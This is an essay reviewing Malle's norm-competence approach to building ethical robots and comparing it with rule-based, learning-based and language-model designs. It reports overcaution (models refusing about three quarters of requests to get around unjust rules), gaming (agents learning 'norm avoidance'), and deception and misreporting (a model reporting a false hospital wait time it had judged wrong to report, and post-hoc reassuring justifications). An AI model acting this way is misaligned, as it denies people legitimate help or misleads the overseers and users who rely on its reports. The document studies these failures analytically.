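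Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no asymmetry in how people blame humans and machines. In their first two studies, participants blamed agents who violated a norm more than agents who conformed to it, and the effect was the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans if they see the machines as autonomous.

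This supports Malle's view of norms but contradicts his view of blame, at least as a general claim. The two findings may be compatible. In a dilemma, both choices break a norm and both have a decent justification, so blame depends heavily on which justifications people think of. Justifications matter much less when one agent clearly breaks a norm and another clearly complies. The asymmetry in blame is also small enough that a study could easily miss it.

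Another experiment had the opposite result from the 2015 experiments. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, Yuyan Zhang and her colleagues found that people blamed an AI more than a human for acting in the trolley dilemma.

### Does this justify a utilitarian machine?

Some researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from the 2015 data than Malle now does. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, by Zhang and her colleagues, describes AI agents as "expected—and possibly obligated—to make utilitarian choices". *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments as an extension of Malle's idea. The researchers who ran them concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

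Malle and his co-authors don't conclude from this that designers should build robots that always save the greater number. They came closest in 2016, when they tentatively wrote that people find the sacrifice "normatively more acceptable" in mechanical robots than in humans. By 2021, Komatsu and colleagues wanted to know which norms and decision processes designers should build into robots that make such serious decisions, and were explicit that they weren't using the dilemma to find out which philosophical theory people prefer.

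The data don't support building a utilitarian robot either. The asymmetry compares a robot with a human, but a designer has to choose between two actions by the same robot. In the 2021 chute experiment, people blamed the robot more than the human for not sacrificing the miner, but they blamed it much more for the sacrifice (42) than for refraining (24). A designer who wanted to minimise blame would have this robot do nothing. The sacrifice drew less blame only in the 2016 studies of mechanical robots, and by seven points at most.

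Saying that people "expect" a machine to be utilitarian is also ambiguous. It can mean that they predict the machine will act that way or that they demand it, and on Malle's definition only a demand can support a norm. Participants in the 2015 and 2021 experiments judged whether the sacrifice was *permissible*, which isn't a demand, since someone can think that a robot may divert the train without thinking that it must. Participants in the drone studies judged what the agent should do, and their answers were the same for humans and machines.

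Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, show that the decisions people expect from an AI can differ greatly from the ones they approve of. In four studies with 2,604 participants, they compared human and AI advisors on moral dilemmas. Participants expected the AI to make utilitarian decisions, but they were averse to taking moral advice from it. They were also more averse to utilitarian advice than to non-utilitarian advice, whether it came from a human or an AI. Even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human.

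Trust in an advisor may not carry over to a robot that acts. Myers and Everett themselves cite a 2019 study of self-driving cars by Young and Monroe, in which people trusted decision-makers more if they made the utilitarian choice. Still, a machine can lose people's trust by behaving as they predict. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military advisors, one participant rejected a robot's moral advice because it "only sees the end goal".

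Even if people strongly and consistently demanded the utilitarian choice in the mine, designers could infer little from that about other situations. The robot lifeguard, for example, would need to consider who caused the accident. A designer who built in "save the most people" based on the train stories would get that case wrong by the participants' own standards.

### Giving reasons

For design, Malle and Scheutz conclude instead that a machine will have to state its justifications if people can't work them out for themselves. This gives moral communication, one of Malle's five elements of competence, a more specific purpose. People may give a human repairman who refrains from acting the benefit of the doubt without an explanation, but they probably won't do the same for a robot.

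Phillips and Malle examined this in a 2025 article for *Scientific Reports*, *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust*. Summarising the finding in his talk, Malle said that justifications affect people's trust in both humans and robots, even when people disagree morally with the decision. This is useful because a robot in a real dilemma will always disappoint someone. If the mine robot leaves the switch alone, it could explain that it would not kill a man who was in no danger. Someone who would have diverted the train might still be willing to work with it.

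However, a justification can also create trust that a robot hasn't earned. A designer could have one program choose the action and another write the most reassuring reason for it afterwards. People then couldn't use the explanation to predict what the robot will do next time. Malle lists both truthfulness and explanation among the things a transparent machine needs. Here truthfulness has to be fairly strict, meaning that the stated reason must be the one that determined the choice. This is easier to check in a robot with explicit norms, such as one controlled by a behaviour tree, because engineers can compare its stated reason with the branch it followed.

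People can sometimes justify a robot's behavior themselves. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, which Malle co-wrote, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked people about different kinds of deception by robots. The researchers suggest that when a robot lies about something in the outside world, people can justify it because they understand the kind motives behind human lies. When a robot concealed one of its own capabilities, for example by hiding a camera, participants offered the fewest justifications and were most likely to hold someone other than the robot partly responsible. The researchers think that only a very powerful competing norm could outweigh people's disapproval of this kind of deception.

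## How does norm competence compare with other ways to build ethical machines?

A robot needs some record of the norms behind its actions to explain itself truthfully. Engineers could write the rules in advance, let the machine learn from behaviour or rewards, or use a language model that has learned norms from text. Malle and his co-authors combine the first two. They had worked out most of their proposal before language models became capable.

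### Rules written in advance

The traditional approach is to program a machine with explicit rules or an ethical theory. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) say logic-based methods have dominated machine ethics, with many attempts to turn utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics into programs.

Malle and Scheutz think that nobody can program the whole network of human norms in advance, because there are too many norms, they differ between settings, and communities keep changing them. Malle and colleagues point out that even with a correct rule of the form "if C, then A", a robot still has to recognise when C holds and find the right kind of A. If the rule is to knock before entering a resident's room, the robot has to decide whether an open door makes a difference and how loudly to knock at 3 a.m.

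In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents. As agents become more capable, the number of situations they may face grows rapidly, so any list of rules will be incomplete and need interpretation.

A robot that followed a single ethical theory would still need to know the local norms. A principle like "do whatever produces the most wellbeing" applies everywhere and gives the robot grounds for rejecting a bad rule. But the robot can't predict how much distress it will cause by walking into a room unless it knows whether people there expect a knock.

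The designer also has to choose the moral theory. In *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, Scallan (2026) reports on a November 2026 tutorial in Manchester on formal ethical agents and robots. There, Marcus Pivato of the Sorbonne's economics centre presented a proposal that treats moral theories as voters and combines their rankings of the available actions. This avoids relying on a single theory, but somebody still has to decide which theories to include.

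The best argument for explicit rules is that engineers can check them. At the same tutorial, Radu Calinescu of the University of York introduced SLEEC, a framework for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural expectations into precise, checkable rules. In an invented example, an engineer could write that a robot must call a nurse within two minutes of a fall unless the resident refuses help. Before the robot is deployed, software could look for situations where this rule conflicts with another. In his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) adds that logic-based methods can also derive duties that nobody stated, but he thinks they often struggle in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear.

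Malle and Scheutz's objection shows that written rules can't cover everything, but it doesn't defeat this argument. A robot could still benefit from checkable rules for the things that matter most. The norms in their own proposal are explicit, so engineers could check those too. But their robot keeps learning, and earlier checks wouldn't cover the new norms. Engineers would have to repeat the checks after every change or prevent the robot from changing certain rules.

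### Learning from behaviour or reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine tries actions and learns the strategy that earns it the most reward over time. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes behaviour and infers what the agent values. Both are attractive because nobody has to list the norms. Malle and colleagues accept that inverse reinforcement learning can pick up patterns of behaviour in specific contexts and may capture how strong a norm is. Alcaraz thinks learning methods also cope well with complex environments that logic-based methods can't handle.

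The main objection in 2019 was that these machines learn how to behave without learning any norms. If a robot watched a classroom where the students stay seated and the teacher walks around, Malle and colleagues think it would conclude that the teacher is violating the norms, because it has no way to represent a norm that applies only to some people. It also can't tell whether an action benefits the person who does it or the community. It learns only which action is "best", and an action could be best because of a norm, a desire, a habit or physical convenience. People walk upright, for example, because of their anatomy, not because anyone demands it.

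Such a machine can't say what it has learned or recognise that two norms conflict. Suppose training has given the care-home robot a slightly higher expected reward for sounding the alarm after a fall than for keeping quiet. It does the right thing, but when a resident asks why it woke her, it can only cite the two expected rewards. It can't tell her that it weighed her sleep against someone else's safety.

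Seven years later, Knoks and Slavkovik make nearly the same complaint, that a reinforcement learner can't justify a decision beyond the uninformative statement that it maximised its reward. They add that we may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" as an explanation from a person who serves us a vegan lunch, but would be less willing to accept it from a machine. This fits Malle's view that people don't readily supply justifications on a robot's behalf.

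A robot that learns by trial and error could also upset hospital patients while learning what upsets them. It could practise in a virtual world instead, but Malle and colleagues warned in 2019 that building one might be as hard as building the norms into the robot. Their later plan for a Norm Learning Game would require some of that work.

These objections apply only to the usual learning algorithms. Malle and colleagues cite work by Kasenberg and Scheutz on algorithms that learn explicit norms from observed behaviour and can therefore recognise conflicts between those norms.

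### The hybrid design

Malle and colleagues conclude that "for the foreseeable future" the safest and most effective design is a hybrid. Researchers would identify the legal, moral and social norms for a robot in a particular role and community, and engineers would build these in as a starting set. The robot would then revise them by learning from instruction, behaviour and disapproval, and ask for advice when necessary.

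The authors credit the hybrid idea to Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, whose 2005 article *Artificial Morality* discussed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Malle and colleagues' contribution is mostly psychological. They specify properties the starting norms should have, such as being specific to a context and graded in strength, and propose to find these norms by studying people instead of deriving them from a theory.

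Hybrids can still go wrong. Alcaraz built one in which a reasoning engine judges a reinforcement learner's actions using arguments from several stakeholders. He warns that agents like this may learn *norm avoidance*, which means gaming their norms, for instance by making a norm no longer apply. A robot that has to be quiet while residents are asleep could wake them so that it no longer has to be quiet. Malle's account of compliance explains what is wrong with this, since the robot isn't being quiet *because* people demand it, but the account doesn't include a way for engineers to prevent it.

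### What language models change

In his 2025 talk, Malle asked what it would take for a language model to be morally trustworthy. He drew on a study in which people sorted 41 words and phrases about trust into groups. Their answers formed five clusters, two about performance (competence and reliability) and three about morality (being ethical, transparent and benevolent).

Malle proposed that language models should have these three moral dimensions. To be ethical, a model would need norm competence, kept up to date by continuing feedback. To be transparent, it would have to monitor itself, explain itself and be truthful. For benevolence, Malle listed social manners, goals, perspective-taking and empathy. He didn't say whether language models could meet these requirements, and wrote only "LLMs???" beside the list.

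He also asked whether it makes sense to treat a language model as an agent with trustworthiness. He answered that the critical point is whether people do so, and under what conditions. About 20% of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and people are more likely to decline when the robot is simple.

Language models have overcome some of the limits that Malle and colleagues described in 2019. One was that a machine learning from observation would have too few examples to grasp how much norms depend on context, but language models learn from enormous amounts of text. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9,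 and asked models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of participants.

The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they were predicting the average while people gave their own ratings. Still, this is strong evidence that a machine can learn graded, context-specific norms without anyone programming them. The models tended to make the same errors, so a designer can't rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but the average was 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and scripture.

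Another limit was that learning systems couldn't express what they had learned. A language model can state a norm, describe how it conflicts with another and suggest which should give way. Lazar thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, but he also says they can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. So they can explain themselves in Malle's sense, but it is much harder to know whether their explanations are truthful.

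There is less evidence about whether a model can adopt the norms of a particular community, such as one care home. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Only 13 tested whether a model could adjust its moral outlook in response to a prompt, and only three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information, though a norm-competent robot would have to do both.

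### Noticing what matters and acting on it

Almost all of those papers also used cases that someone had already edited to make the morally relevant facts easy to find. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this help, using six models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first experiment, the models and ordinary people analysed 12 published cases, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models were better than people at identifying the morally relevant facts, and none was significantly worse than people on any of the five questions that assessors answered. GPT-4o identified the facts best, with a score equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with the human answers.

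In the second experiment, the researchers removed morally loaded language and used 12 new cases in which irrelevant details surrounded the relevant facts. This time, 586 assessors rated three of the six models below ordinary people at identifying the relevant facts. These three models' scores correspond to winning about 41% of comparisons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek V3. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people.

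The human standard was fairly high because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case. The published cases may also have been in the models' training data, so the drop could partly be because the models could no longer rely on memory.

Newer models seem to do better. The same group's follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), gave eight models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as unrelated stories and chat histories. The distractions often changed how many morally relevant features a model listed, but the content of its lists stayed much the same. Lazar concludes that this skill "basically seems solved" for short texts, though he acknowledges that the test may not be discriminating enough.

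That conclusion is premature. The researchers compared each model's answers with its own answers to the undistracted cases, so a model that makes the same mistake both times passes. They also preferred cases that scored highly on a dictionary of moral words, whereas the earlier experiment had removed such language. This difference matters for Malle's idea that a robot could use words like "wrong" to recognize that a moral question has come up, because a resident who needs help may describe what happened without using any.

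A model may identify everything relevant and still not act on it. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* examined this with acts that are taboo but harmless. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped with them when asked directly. It always refused in a control scenario where the person had openly malicious intentions.

The researchers see this as a failure to turn moral judgment into action, but Malle's distinction between levels of demand suggests a more favorable reading. People frown upon many things without thinking that others must refuse to help with them. A model that helps someone break a harmless taboo but refuses to help with malice may be treating the first as "frowned upon" and the second as "forbidden", which is what a norm-competent machine should do.

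In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) provides clearer evidence of a gap between judgment and action. He asked small open models which action was right in a scenario, and separately put them in the position of the person who had to act. In one scenario, a hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, but the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that an employee should report the true figure. When put in the employee's position, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

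About one time in five across the scenarios that passed his screening, the model did what it had judged to be wrong. Malle and Scheutz noted a similar gap between judgment and action in young children.

This gap doesn't seem to be unavoidable in language models. Two of the models shared the same underlying weights, and only the one with Meta's later training had the gap. Reasoning about the stakes before acting also reduced the gap in the models that had it. For now, though, a designer can't assume that a language model will follow the norms it states. It may be more sensible to have the model suggest a starting set of norms, which people then correct and store in an explicit structure such as a behaviour tree.

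### When the community is wrong

The main objection to Malle's approach is that even a machine that follows human norms well may follow norms that are disputed or, as his definition allows, unjust.

Malle and colleagues address part of this in 2019, admitting that some people will be bad teachers and that a few will try to corrupt the robot. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse, and Chappie, a film robot that grows up among criminals. They reply that children face the same problem, and that we have to rely on the wider community to compensate for bad teachers and correct a machine that goes wrong.

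This is a reasonable answer when the bad teachers are outliers. If one nurse teaches the robot to ignore a resident's call bell, her colleagues can correct it. But suppose the whole night shift ignores the bells and expects new staff to do the same. The robot would learn this as a strong and widespread norm. If one nurse objected, her feedback would look like that of a bad teacher, and the community's corrections would make the robot worse. The comparison with children doesn't help much here, because children can grow up to reject what they were taught, and Malle and colleagues don't explain how a robot could do this.

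Experiments on language models show that a machine can recognise a bad rule and still refuse to help someone evade it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. The 18 model configurations they tested refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases the models engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve compliance, but they usually declined to help anyway.

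The refusals were common even when helping posed no independent safety risk, though some caution is understandable when a model has only one side of the story. More reasoning may not fix this. When Reblitz-Richardson tested cases in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning before acting pushed two of the models towards following the rule.

Disputed norms raise a different problem. Suppose the staff want the robot to report every resident who gets up at night, while the residents demand that it respect their privacy. Malle's notation can record which community holds each norm, so the robot could store both and compare how strongly each group insists. But neither the strength of a demand nor the number of people behind it shows who is entitled to decide. The residents could easily be overruled because there are fewer of them or they complain less.

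The hybrid design partly solves this problem. Designers could include a few legal and moral norms that local teaching can't change, such as a ban on ignoring calls for help, and engineers could check that the robot always obeys them. But Malle and colleagues don't say which norms should have this protection or who should choose them. The community's demands can't settle the question, because these norms are meant to override those demands when they are wrong.

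Lazar discusses a similar choice for far more powerful systems. He would rather constrain them as liberals constrain the state than build in one demanding conception of morality. The systems could then act only in ways that can be justified to the people subject to them. In a care home, this would give residents a claim against the robot even if all the staff disagreed with them. Designers would also have to defend a political theory, which they can't do by studying a community's norms.
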